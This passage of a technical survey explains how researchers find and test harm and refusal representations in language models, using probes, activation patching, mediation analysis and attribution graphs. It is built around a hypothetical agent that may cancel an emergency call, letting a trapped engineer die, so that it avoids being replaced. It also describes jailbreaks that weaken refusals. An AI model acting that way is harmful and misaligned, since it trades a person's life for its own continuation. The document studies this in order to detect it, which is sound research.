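Next they built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, each as a difference of means. Llama3 refused up to 94% of harmless instructions when they added the harmfulness direction and 100% when they added the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers could not tell from refusals alone whether the directions represented different things, so they devised a task in which the two should shift the model's answer in opposite ways.

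In this reply-inversion task, the researchers appended a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A harmless instruction should therefore get "No", a word typical of refusals, and a harmful one should get "Certainly", a word typical of compliance. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting that direction tended to produce "Certainly". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. These results are from Qwen2 and Llama3.

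Adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals in one task and "Certainly" in the other, which is good evidence that the direction is more than a push towards refusing. The harmfulness and refusal directions are harder to compare with each other, because the researchers added them in different places. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens because it had little effect on the instruction alone. A direction that represents sinister subject matter, rather than harm, might also make a model answer "Certainly" when asked whether a prompt could cause harm.

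Different categories of harm also had different harmfulness directions. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal directions. Subtracting that category's own harmfulness direction from its requests produced "No" in 100% of cases. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in 32% of cases, and subtracting an average over all categories did so in 52%. An experimenter who suppressed an average harm direction in the server-room agent could therefore leave much of the relevant information in place and wrongly conclude that the agent's representation of harm played no part in its choice.

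Zhao and colleagues also found that models sometimes complied with a request while their activations still represented it as harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, though persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. Cases like these, where the model acts while the representation is present, are needed to test whether the model acted in order to cause harm, counted the harm against acting but acted anyway, or represented the harm without it affecting the action. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof in small models and leave open whether larger models separate harmfulness from refusal in the same way.

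### The same distinction in models that use tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open models respond to the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. All eight refused less often when given tools. The refusal rate fell by 16 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B and by 84 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%.

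The harm and refusal directions that Rodríguez and colleagues found pointed nearly the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.76 and 0.97 of the highest value that noise in the estimates would allow. They measured both directions just before the first token of the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations group by refusal. A harm direction from that position may therefore consist largely of refusal, so the result does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues. A researcher who wants to separate the two directions would do better to measure them earlier in the prompt.

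The drop in refusals when models have tools seems to come mainly from how they turn harm information into refusal, rather than from registering less harm. At equal harm scores, the models still refused more often in conversation than with tools. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, the version of a request with tools did score lower on the harm direction for at least 81% of requests. But this shift may not be specific to harm, because adding tools changes many things about a prompt and the activations moved in many directions at once. Rodríguez and colleagues compared the shift along the harm direction with the shifts along 400 random directions, scaling each by how much activations normally vary along it. The shift along the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles, so it was no larger than the shift along a typical random direction.

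In the same experiments, harm directions found in conversation had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.91 on prompts with tools, which is good enough for detecting harm. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The transfer is much weaker for interventions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conversational and tool-use directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.22, so removing the conversational direction would leave about 95% of the squared length of the tool-use direction.

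Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, report nearly the opposite geometry in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They took the harm direction from the user's input and the refusal direction from the point where the model gives its verdict. The two were almost perpendicular at every layer, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10. The signal that distinguishes harmful input was weak and peaked in the middle layers, while the change that produces the refusal was large and came late. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measured the directions at different positions, so a low similarity is less surprising than it would be at a single position.

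Kompella and Mahajan found that the harm direction influenced refusal in their model, but only if they kept applying it. When they added it once, at layer 10, refusal became more likely according to a readout at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the final layer. When they added it at every step of text generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of them, and the harm direction caused refusals on only 4% of benign requests. A researcher who had tried only the single change would have wrongly concluded that the harm representation had no influence on refusal. The one model they tested writes out its reasoning before answering, and the result may not carry over to models that don't.

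### From harmful requests to harmful actions

All of these directions come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so they indicate whether the user is asking for something bad. In the server room case, the user's request to handle alarms is harmless, and the danger comes from a building fault. The plan-failure test requires the action-harm link, the information that cancelling this call will kill this person. A model could have an excellent representation of harmful requests that never activates in this case.

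A probe could also respond to harmful-sounding words rather than to the harm an action would cause. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied harm probes trained on chat data to agents that browse the web. The probes gave high scores to explicitly harmful words such as "hacking tools", even in agents that failed to refuse the task. According to the paper, the chat data may have made the probes less accurate. In the server-room prompt, the words "trapped" and "oxygen" could produce a high score whether or not the model represented what cancelling would do.

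Work on how models represent the consequences of their own actions appears to be scarce, and the closest studies measure something slightly different. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) distinguishes harmful content, which is visible in a message, from unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits the situation. To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers compared pairs of transcripts with identical messages and the same final action. The two versions differed only in that one had lost information from the description of the tool the agent called. A direction built from other pairs gave the unsafe version the higher score in up to 98% of cases in general-purpose models. It did no better than chance when the same edit was made to the description of a tool the agent never called, so it was responding to the relation between the action and the tool rather than to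 the edit alone.

The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly perpendicular through most layers. Directions for the same kind of harm, estimated from separate halves of the data, had similarities above 0.8, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. A direction for harmful content is therefore a poor guide to whether an action is unsafe in its context. But a call counts as "unsafe" here if it doesn't match its tool, its authorisation or the source of the instruction, even if it hurts nobody. The models were also reading finished transcripts, so the experiment did not show what an agent represents while it is choosing an action. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reads activations before the agent acts, using autoencoder features and a probe for the risk level of the next tool call, but a risk level may not show whom the call would hurt.

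A model that represents what an action would do may not use that representation when it acts. Chen and colleagues tested three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on scenarios in which a possible action broke a stated policy. They asked each model either to judge the action as allowed or blocked, or to choose what to do next. Sometimes a model judged an action as blocked and still preferred to take it. Probes trained on the judgement task could still detect policy violations when the model was choosing an action, with AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88 at the best layers. But at the standard strength, pushing the activations in the direction that made the model judge an action as blocked affected its choice at most 4% as much as pushing them in a direction built for the choice itself.

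That comparison favours the action direction because the researchers built it from gradients of the action preference. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model first gave its verdict and then, in the same text, chose an action. The researchers changed the activations just before the verdict but kept the written word "BLOCK" fixed. The internal leaning towards "BLOCK" rose sharply, but the later choice moved no more than it did after a random change of the same size. In the Mistral model, swapping in activations from a matched scenario shifted the choice strongly when the written verdict was free to change with them. Some of the influence may therefore pass through the model's written text. In the server room case, a direction found by asking the model whether cancelling would hurt anyone may affect little besides its answer to that question, so the researcher should extract the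 candidate from prompts in which the agent has to choose.

### Prompts that isolate the link

Version B and its twin differ both in whether anyone is in danger and in whether cancelling would hurt someone. The difference of means between them would therefore mix the model's representation of harm with its representation of the link between the action and the harm. Separating the two requires prompts in which the engineer is always in the same danger and only the agent's ability to affect what happens to her changes.

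Suppose that every prompt describes two alarms, one from the room where the engineer is trapped and one from an empty room. The agent handles one alarm and a colleague handles the other. In some prompts, the cancel tool stops the emergency call. In others, it only silences a buzzer in the office and the call goes through. Cancelling kills the engineer only if the agent handles her alarm and the tool stops the call. Let m(1,1) be the mean activation in that case, where the first number says whether the agent handles her alarm and the second whether the tool stops the call. The candidate for the link is:

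v(link) = [m(1,1) − m(1,0)] − [m(0,1) − m(0,0)]

Both brackets contain the effect of reading a different tool description, so that effect cancels out. The danger to the engineer and the alarming vocabulary are the same in all four groups. If the model represents who is behind the alarm and what the tool does but never combines these facts, the brackets are equal and v(link) is zero.

In Jaipersaud and Creager's scenarios, the simulator accepts an action only if the model supplies a registered identifier that appears only in the body of a message. The model therefore cannot carry out the harmful action without having read the relevant facts. Giving each alarm such an identifier would help, because swapping two identifiers would change which room the agent's call belonged to without changing any other words.

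A nonzero v(link) could still reflect the agent's reluctance to cancel as well as the link, because the agent may be willing to cancel in three of the groups but not in the one where cancelling kills someone. The researcher could keep only scenarios in which the agent makes the same choice in all four groups, and check that v(link) is still nonzero. The agent's logit margin might still differ between the groups, so this only reduces the problem.

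### Checks on a candidate

Any candidate representation should respond when the action would injure someone, but not to things that merely tend to accompany injury. This should hold when the wording or setting changes. The table applies these checks to a candidate for the action-harm link.

| Check | Comparison in the server-room case | What a good candidate does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Runs of the same prompt in which the agent cancels or lets the call through | Scores high in both |
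| Violence as a topic | The room is empty, but the mailbox contains a crime story about suffocation | Stays low |
| Negative tone | The room is empty and a furious manager complains about the alarm | Stays low |
| Rule-breaking | Cancelling breaks company policy but the room is empty; cancelling is permitted but the engineer is inside | Low in the first, high in the second |
| Wording | The danger appears only as sensor readings for oxygen and occupancy | Scores high |
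| Kind of harm | Another action would block a patient's medicine | Scores high |
| Chat and tool use | The agent describes its choice in a sentence or makes a tool call | Scores high in both |

Existing directions often fail such checks. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports harm probes with more than 98% accuracy on data like their training data. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, and some probes got almost every example wrong. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned superficial patterns. Maruyama and Pace found one possible reason in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with checkpoints available from throughout training. Harm directions reached an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned anything about harm. After they had the test prompts reworded, those early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. Their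 write-up is an exploratory post that LessWrong's automated screening rejected, so it deserves less weight. But testing early checkpoints is a good control, because a direction that works equally well in an untrained model is detecting the prompts' wording. Anyone with access to early checkpoints can repeat the test.

Adding a direction can also put related words into the output. Khindkar and Povarova added their harmful-versus-ordinary direction while Gemma was refusing to reveal its instructions. Gemma still refused, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions had no such effect. When they instead raised the 250 features most active on harmful prompts, the model refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions. When asked how to learn Spanish, it warned that learning a language was "potentially dangerous". The test sets were small, and the activations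 came from just before the reply, where refusal is prominent. Still, if such an intervention changed the server-room agent's written reasoning, it could have changed only the vocabulary.

A probe that compares harmful tool calls with harmless conversation might detect only that a tool call is coming. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which a probe detected from a model's activations whether the model needed a tool, with AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. This confusion doesn't arise with the server-room agent, which calls a tool whichever way it decides. The same paper cites a result from Fomin and colleagues, whose direction perfectly separated the prompts used to construct it but did not register in any of 143 contexts where the model went on to act unsafely, so a candidate representation needs testing on cases of the behaviour itself.

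A harm direction might also represent harm to the model instead of harm to a person. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a "pain" direction from 25 open models. It responded to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering, while directions for fear and negative emotion did the reverse. In version A, the agent faces replacement and the engineer faces death, so a loosely built harm direction could respond to either. The two kinds of direction might also affect the agent's behavior differently. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction made models refuse, but when Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and told it to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. The table should therefore include an eighth comparison, in which the agent is about to be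 replaced and nobody is in the room. If a candidate direction represents harm to the engineer, its activation should stay low in that case.

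## Activation patching and the arithmetic of mediated effects

Once researchers have a candidate for the harm representation, they can change it and see whether the server-room agent still cancels the call. The crudest method, called ablation, sets the relevant activations to zero, which removes all the information they carry. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations carry the information that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Activation patching can change one of these and leave the others alone by swapping in activations from a different prompt. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, while those from an Italian version of the original sentence change only the language.

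### The procedure

A patching experiment on version A, where the trapped engineer is about to replace the agent, would have six steps.

1. The researcher writes a minimal pair. In one prompt, the badge log lists the engineer as inside the server room, and in the other it lists her as outside. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. The model runs on each prompt, giving an occupied run and an empty run. The researcher records the activations and the probability of each tool call.
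3. The researcher picks the layers, the token positions and the direction to change.
4. The model runs on the occupied prompt again. At the chosen places, the software overwrites the harm representation with its value from the empty run, and the later layers carry on from there.
5. The researcher compares the probability of cancelling, or the logit margin between the two tool calls, with its value in the unpatched runs.
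6. The researcher repeats all this with pairs in other wordings.

The replacement in step 4 can be narrow. Suppose the candidate is a direction v of length 1. Let h be the activation vector in the occupied run and h′ the vector at the same place in the empty run. The patched vector is:

h − (h·v)v + (h′·v)v

The second term removes the occupied run's component along v, and the third adds the empty run's component along v. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

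Replacing the whole vector would be simpler but would show less. Just before the tool call, the vector also encodes which tool the model is likely to call, so swapping all of it would change the action regardless of what made that tool likely. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activations from late in a run already reflect what the earlier layers did, so patching them can transfer a behaviour without showing which earlier information produced it.

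A patch can also be too narrow, because attention can copy the original information back from any position the researcher did not patch. Kompella and Mahajan found that a harm direction they added at a single layer had no effect by the final layer. The researcher may therefore have to overwrite the harm representation at many positions and in every layer from the chosen one onwards.

### Necessity and sufficiency

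The researcher can also patch the other way, by copying the harm representation from the occupied run into the empty one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and call copying from the empty run into the occupied one noising. Noising tests whether the original harm representation was necessary to keep the agent cancelling at its usual rate, while denoising tests whether the harm representation is sufficient to produce that behaviour.

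The results can differ because of how the model combines information. Suppose the agent cancels only if it represents both that the engineer will die and that cancelling stops her rescue. The agent represents neither in the empty run, so adding only the information about her death changes nothing, but removing either piece of information from the occupied run stops the agent from cancelling. Suppose instead that the model stores the information about her death in two places, and either is enough. Removing one copy from the occupied run changes nothing, while adding one to the empty run makes the agent cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases AND and OR gates. In either case, a researcher who patched in only one direction could miss the harm representation's role.

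Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter about the word "necessary". If a patch changes the output on average over a set of prompts, it shows that the patched component can shift the output, but not that it is the only component that could. To claim that a particular action would have been different without the component, a researcher has to say what stays fixed in the comparison. Joshi and colleagues still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the method supported. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so that estimate measures loose wording more than false findings.

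Investigating one cancelled call requires a claim about that particular run. Language models are unusually convenient for this because a researcher with the model and the exact prompt can repeat the computation with a single change. The result applies to that run and that patch, and is weak evidence of how the agent would behave with a different alarm.

### Following a single route

Ordinary patching affects every later component that uses the harm representation. In version A, one component might use it to compute that cancelling would prevent the replacement, and another might use it to produce a refusal. If the harm representation adds 3 to the margin through the first route and subtracts 2.8 through the second, overwriting it changes the margin by only 0.2. The agent would seem to know about the harm without that knowledge affecting its choice, when the harm was both an aim and a reason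 to refuse.

Path patching can separate the routes. It gives the replaced value to one chosen component while the rest of the model receives the original. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a formal way to state and test claims about where in a model a behaviour is located. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also receives A's output and strengthens or cancels its signal. They suggest starting with large pieces of the model and using path patching last, because there are so many possible routes.

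### How steering differs

Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction, so it does not need a second run. Patching sets the harm representation to a value that the model produced on a real prompt, whereas steering shifts it by an arbitrary amount, which may take it outside its normal range. If a large enough push makes the agent let the call through, that shows the direction can control the action, but not that its ordinary value did so in the original run. Joshi and colleagues draw the same distinction between being able to control a behaviour and having found the variable that the model uses.

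Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared steered and unsteered runs of the same prompts in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used a fast approximation to patching to find which connections carried the effect of steering on refusal. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of this effect. In two of the models, they also built steering directions by three methods. These directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through largely the same connections, and the connections found for one direction worked for the others. So a researcher who successfully steers the server-room agent with one direction can't conclude that this direction is the agent's harm representation, because a rather different direction might have worked just as well.

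### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis is a way to combine the probabilities that patching produces. The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland worked out the main definitions in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl generalized them in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, reposted in 2013).

Let X be 1 if the prompt puts the engineer inside the server room and 0 if it puts her outside. M is the harm representation, and Y is the probability that the agent cancels the call. M(x′) is the value M takes when X = x′. Y(x, M(x′)) is the probability of cancelling when X = x but M has the value it would have had under x′. This describes an ordinary run when x and x′ are the same and a patched run when they differ.

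Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The total effect is how much the engineer's presence changes the probability of cancelling. The direct effect is the change in that probability when the prompt places the engineer in the room but the harm representation is held at its empty-room value. The indirect effect is the change when the model gets the original empty-room prompt and only the harm representation is set to its value with the engineer present.

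"Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it would have had by itself, not one the researcher picked. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If we give him the drug but hold his aspirin at zero, the amount he takes without the drug, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead give him a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug works, and Pearl calls its effect a controlled direct effect.

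In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A model can run on the same prompt any number of times, so patching gives all four probabilities directly. It is still uncertain whether M is the harm representation.

### Version A in numbers

Suppose patching the agent in version A gives these invented results:

| Prompt | Source of the harm representation | Notation | Probability of cancelling |
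| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupied | Occupied run | Y(1, M(1)) | 0.60 |
| Empty | Empty run | Y(0, M(0)) | 0.20 |
| Occupied | Empty run | Y(1, M(0)) | 0.30 |
| Empty | Occupied run | Y(0, M(1)) | 0.45 |

The total effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the natural indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. These two add up to 0.35, which is 0.05 less than the total effect.

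The indirect effect is positive, so the harm representation makes this agent more likely to cancel. In version B, where the plan doesn't need the engineer's death, the indirect effect could well be negative. The direct effect of 0.10 comes from influence that bypasses the patched activations. For example, the model may separately represent that the engineer will not be at work tomorrow. The remaining 0.05 is an interaction. The harm representation raises the probability of cancelling by 0.25 in the empty-room prompt but by 0.30 in the prompt with the engineer inside, so something else in the second prompt makes the representation slightly more influential.

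There are two ways to calculate the share of the effect that the harm representation mediates. Adding the harm representation to the empty run gives 0.25 out of 0.40, or 62.5%. Removing it from the occupied run gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 out of 0.40, or 75%. The results differ because the first calculation counts the interaction as part of the direct effect, while the second counts it as part of the indirect effect.

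Both calculations appear in the literature, sometimes under the same name. Pearl's indirect effect starts from the reference condition, here the empty room. He proves that the total effect equals this indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the occupied to the empty prompt. In version A, the indirect effect is 0.25 and the reverse direct effect is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, so the total is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. In linear systems, the total is simply the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but language models are not linear. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, instead measures the natural indirect effect from the treated condition, here the occupied room, because this version and the direct effect add up to the total. Robins and Greenland called this version the total indirect effect, according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018).

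In version A, the choice makes a difference of 12.5 percentage points, but the difference can be far larger. If the agent cancels only when the harm representation and some other information are both present, adding the harm representation to the empty run does nothing, and removing it from the occupied run stops the cancelling completely. The harm representation then mediates 0% of the effect by the first calculation and 100% by the second. If either one is enough on its own, the figures are reversed. A researcher should therefore publish all four probabilities, or at least say which direction the patch went.

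### Probabilities and logit margins

The size of the interaction also depends on the measurement scale. If the agent has only the two tools to choose from, the four probabilities correspond to logit margins of 0.41, −1.39, −0.85 and −0.20. The total effect on the margin is 1.79, the direct effect 0.54, the indirect effect 1.19 and the interaction 0.07. The mediated share is 66% without the interaction and 70% with it. Most of the apparent interaction in version A came from measuring in probabilities, which change less for the same shift in margin when they are near 0 or 1.

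Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, because a component that adds to the residual stream can easily shift that difference by a fixed amount.

Measuring effects in probability can also miss components that hold an action back, a serious weakness when testing whether harm weighs against an action. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The task was to complete sentences such as "John gave a book to" with the name of the other person in the story. One attention head (a unit within a layer's attention) was known to work against the right answer. But in the run that the researchers patched into, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's measured effect on probability, −0.022, was too small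 to stand out from the other heads, but its effect on logit difference did stand out. Similarly, if the server-room agent cancels in only 2% of runs, a harm representation that restrains it further can barely change that probability, but it can still lower the margin by several points.

A patch that simply damages the model tends to even out its answers, which can look like a partial success on the logit margin. In version A, such damage would push the probability of cancelling in the empty run from 0.20 towards 0.50, so the result of 0.45 could in principle come from damage alone. The patch in the other direction is more convincing because it lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.30, past the even split. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends control patches that replace unrelated activations. If a random direction of the same size also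 moved the empty run to 0.45, the indirect effect of 0.25 would not be evidence about harm.

### Choosing the second prompt

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a sentence about the country that Angela Merkel leads with one about the country that Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds the components that deal with the leader's identity. It does not find the ones that recognise that the answer should be a country, because they behave the same in both runs. Both server-room prompts contain an emergency alarm, so if the agent has a general caution about alarms, patching between them won't reveal it. Different second prompts isolate different parts of the case:

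| Change to the occupied prompt in version A | What differs between the runs | What a patch can trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer is outside the room | The danger and the benefit of cancelling | Her death, its usefulness to the agent, or both |
| A visitor with no say over the agent is trapped instead | The benefit of cancelling | What the agent stands to gain |
| The tool silences an office buzzer and the call goes through | What cancelling does | The action-harm link and the benefit that depends on it |
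| The alarm message is in French | The language | Nothing about harm |

The calculation for version A used the first change, which removes both her death and its benefit to the agent. If the patched activations represent both, an indirect effect of 0.25 does not show which of them mattered. Patching only along a well-tested harm direction reduces this problem if the direction doesn't also track the benefit.

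### From gender bias to factual recall

Jesse Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They changed the gender in a prompt and measured how much of the resulting change in GPT-2's output passed through its attention heads. In every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, the indirect effect through all the heads together was larger than the direct effect.

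In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, to find where a model recalls facts. They added random noise to the tokens that named a fact's subject, such as a landmark, so that the model could no longer recall the fact. Then they restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones let the model recall it again. They concluded that recall happens mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

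Zhang and Nanda tested how far such conclusions depend on the method. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the noise method gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped one subject for a similar one, as in a minimal pair, the peak was hardly visible. Across their settings, the noise method's peak was two to five times as high. The metric also mattered. With swapped subjects, the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, though they don't call the earlier results illusory, and they recommend swaps wherever suitable words exist. For the server-room agent, this favours changing "inside" to "outside" over scrambling the sentence about the engineer.

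### Mediation analysis of harmful text

Two groups applied mediation analysis to harmful requests in 2026. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, studied six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their treatment was a change from a harmless to a harmful request, such as asking for a tutorial on how to make a bomb instead of a book. Their mediators were whole layers, the attention or MLP part of a layer, and small blocks of neurons. Their outcome was the model's probability distribution over the next token. To measure the indirect effect, they patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and calculated:

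IE(M) = D(harmful run, harmless run) − D(patched run, harmless run)

D sums the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. A positive value means the patch made the output more like the output for the harmless request.

The effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last one. It came mainly from the MLPs, where it was about 0.15 in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLP layers generate harmful content and signal its harmfulness, and that the last layer acts as a gate. They used this finding to build a defence that steers the three late layers with the largest effects, which improved the model's handling of harmful requests by about 4%.

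This interpretation is open to doubt. Requests about bombs and books differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, and the outcome measure responds to any change in the next token. In the paper's worked example, patches at layers 22 and 24 changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word begins a refusal or a set of instructions. The results for whole layers are also hard to reconcile with the described method. According to the paper, the intervention replaced every hidden state in a layer with its harmless counterpart. If that covered the whole residual stream, the later layers would have received exactly what they received in the harmless run, so the output would have matched the harmless output whichever layer the researchers patched, and the last layer could not have scored below zero. Perhaps the intervention replaced something narrower, or the paired prompts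 had different lengths and the activations ended up at the wrong positions.

Most patching work measures only one output token, but a refusal or a flattering review takes many. In the second study, *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whole responses. The treatment was a change at a single place in the prompt, for example from instructions for planting a flower to instructions for planting a bomb. The mediator was a single attention head. They first recorded the model's normal response to each prompt, then ran the flower prompt with one head's activation patched in from the bomb prompt. The outcome was the log-probability of the full bomb response minus that of the full flower response.

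They call this score an indirect effect, but they do not subtract the same difference in the unpatched run, so a score of zero does not mean that the head had no effect. The omitted amount is the same for every head, so it does not change the ranking they needed to choose which heads to steer.

Tests of the method covered three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks (inducing refusal, reducing flattery and writing in verse), with 50 pairs of prompts for each task. Steering counted as successful only if another model gave the response full marks for showing the intended behaviour, staying on topic and reading fluently. Averaged over all settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with the heads that patching had ranked highest, 34% with heads chosen with probes, 27% with heads chosen at random and 26% with heads chosen by ablation. On new sets of prompts, the refusal steering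 succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time, depending on the model.

Patching's advantage over probes is modest and did not hold everywhere. In OLMo-13B, probes did slightly better than patching for refusal with the most successful type of steering. In the flattery task, steering a random 3% of the heads worked every time on the original prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also report that steering all the heads at once sometimes worked as well as steering the selected ones. A high rank therefore shows that a head is a good place to intervene, but not that the behaviour depends on it.

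Neither study tests intention, because in both the treatment changes what a user asks for, and the model never has a goal of its own that the harm could serve or obstruct. A refusal to explain how to plant a bomb might involve a representation of harm as a reason against answering, but it might equally involve a learned association between the word "bomb" and refusal. The whole-response method could still be useful in the server room, because a tool call also spans several tokens. A researcher could patch the harm representation and compare the log-probabilities of the complete call that cancels the alert and the complete call that lets it through. The treatment would then change what the agent's own action does to the engineer.

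## Attribution graphs as maps of the route from harm to action

Patching only tests a route that a researcher has already thought of. A researcher who doesn't suspect that the server-room agent connects the engineer's death with its own replacement won't patch that connection, but an attribution graph can suggest it. The graph maps which features influenced which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. Researchers can look in it for routes from harm to the tool call, then test those routes in the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains how to build one. The work used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

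### The replacement model

MLPs are hard to trace because their units mix concepts and combine inputs nonlinearly. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute called a transcoder. It uses sparse features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

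f(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

m̂(L) = D(1→L) f(1) + D(2→L) f(2) + … + D(L→L) f(L)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, f(k) holds the feature activations, and m̂(L) is the predicted MLP output at layer L. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training shrinks the gap between predicted and real outputs and penalises having many active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

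Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

The researchers then correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add the difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one as a fixed error term. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from the others, and hold these patterns and the rescaling factors fixed. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

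### From features to a graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's direct influence on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Each edge's weight is the source's activity on this prompt multiplied by how strongly each unit of that activity pushes the target up or down. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate next tokens.

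Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1, which gives a matrix P. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is:

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A person then reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels the features, and groups those with similar roles.

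The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

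### Checking a graph in the original model

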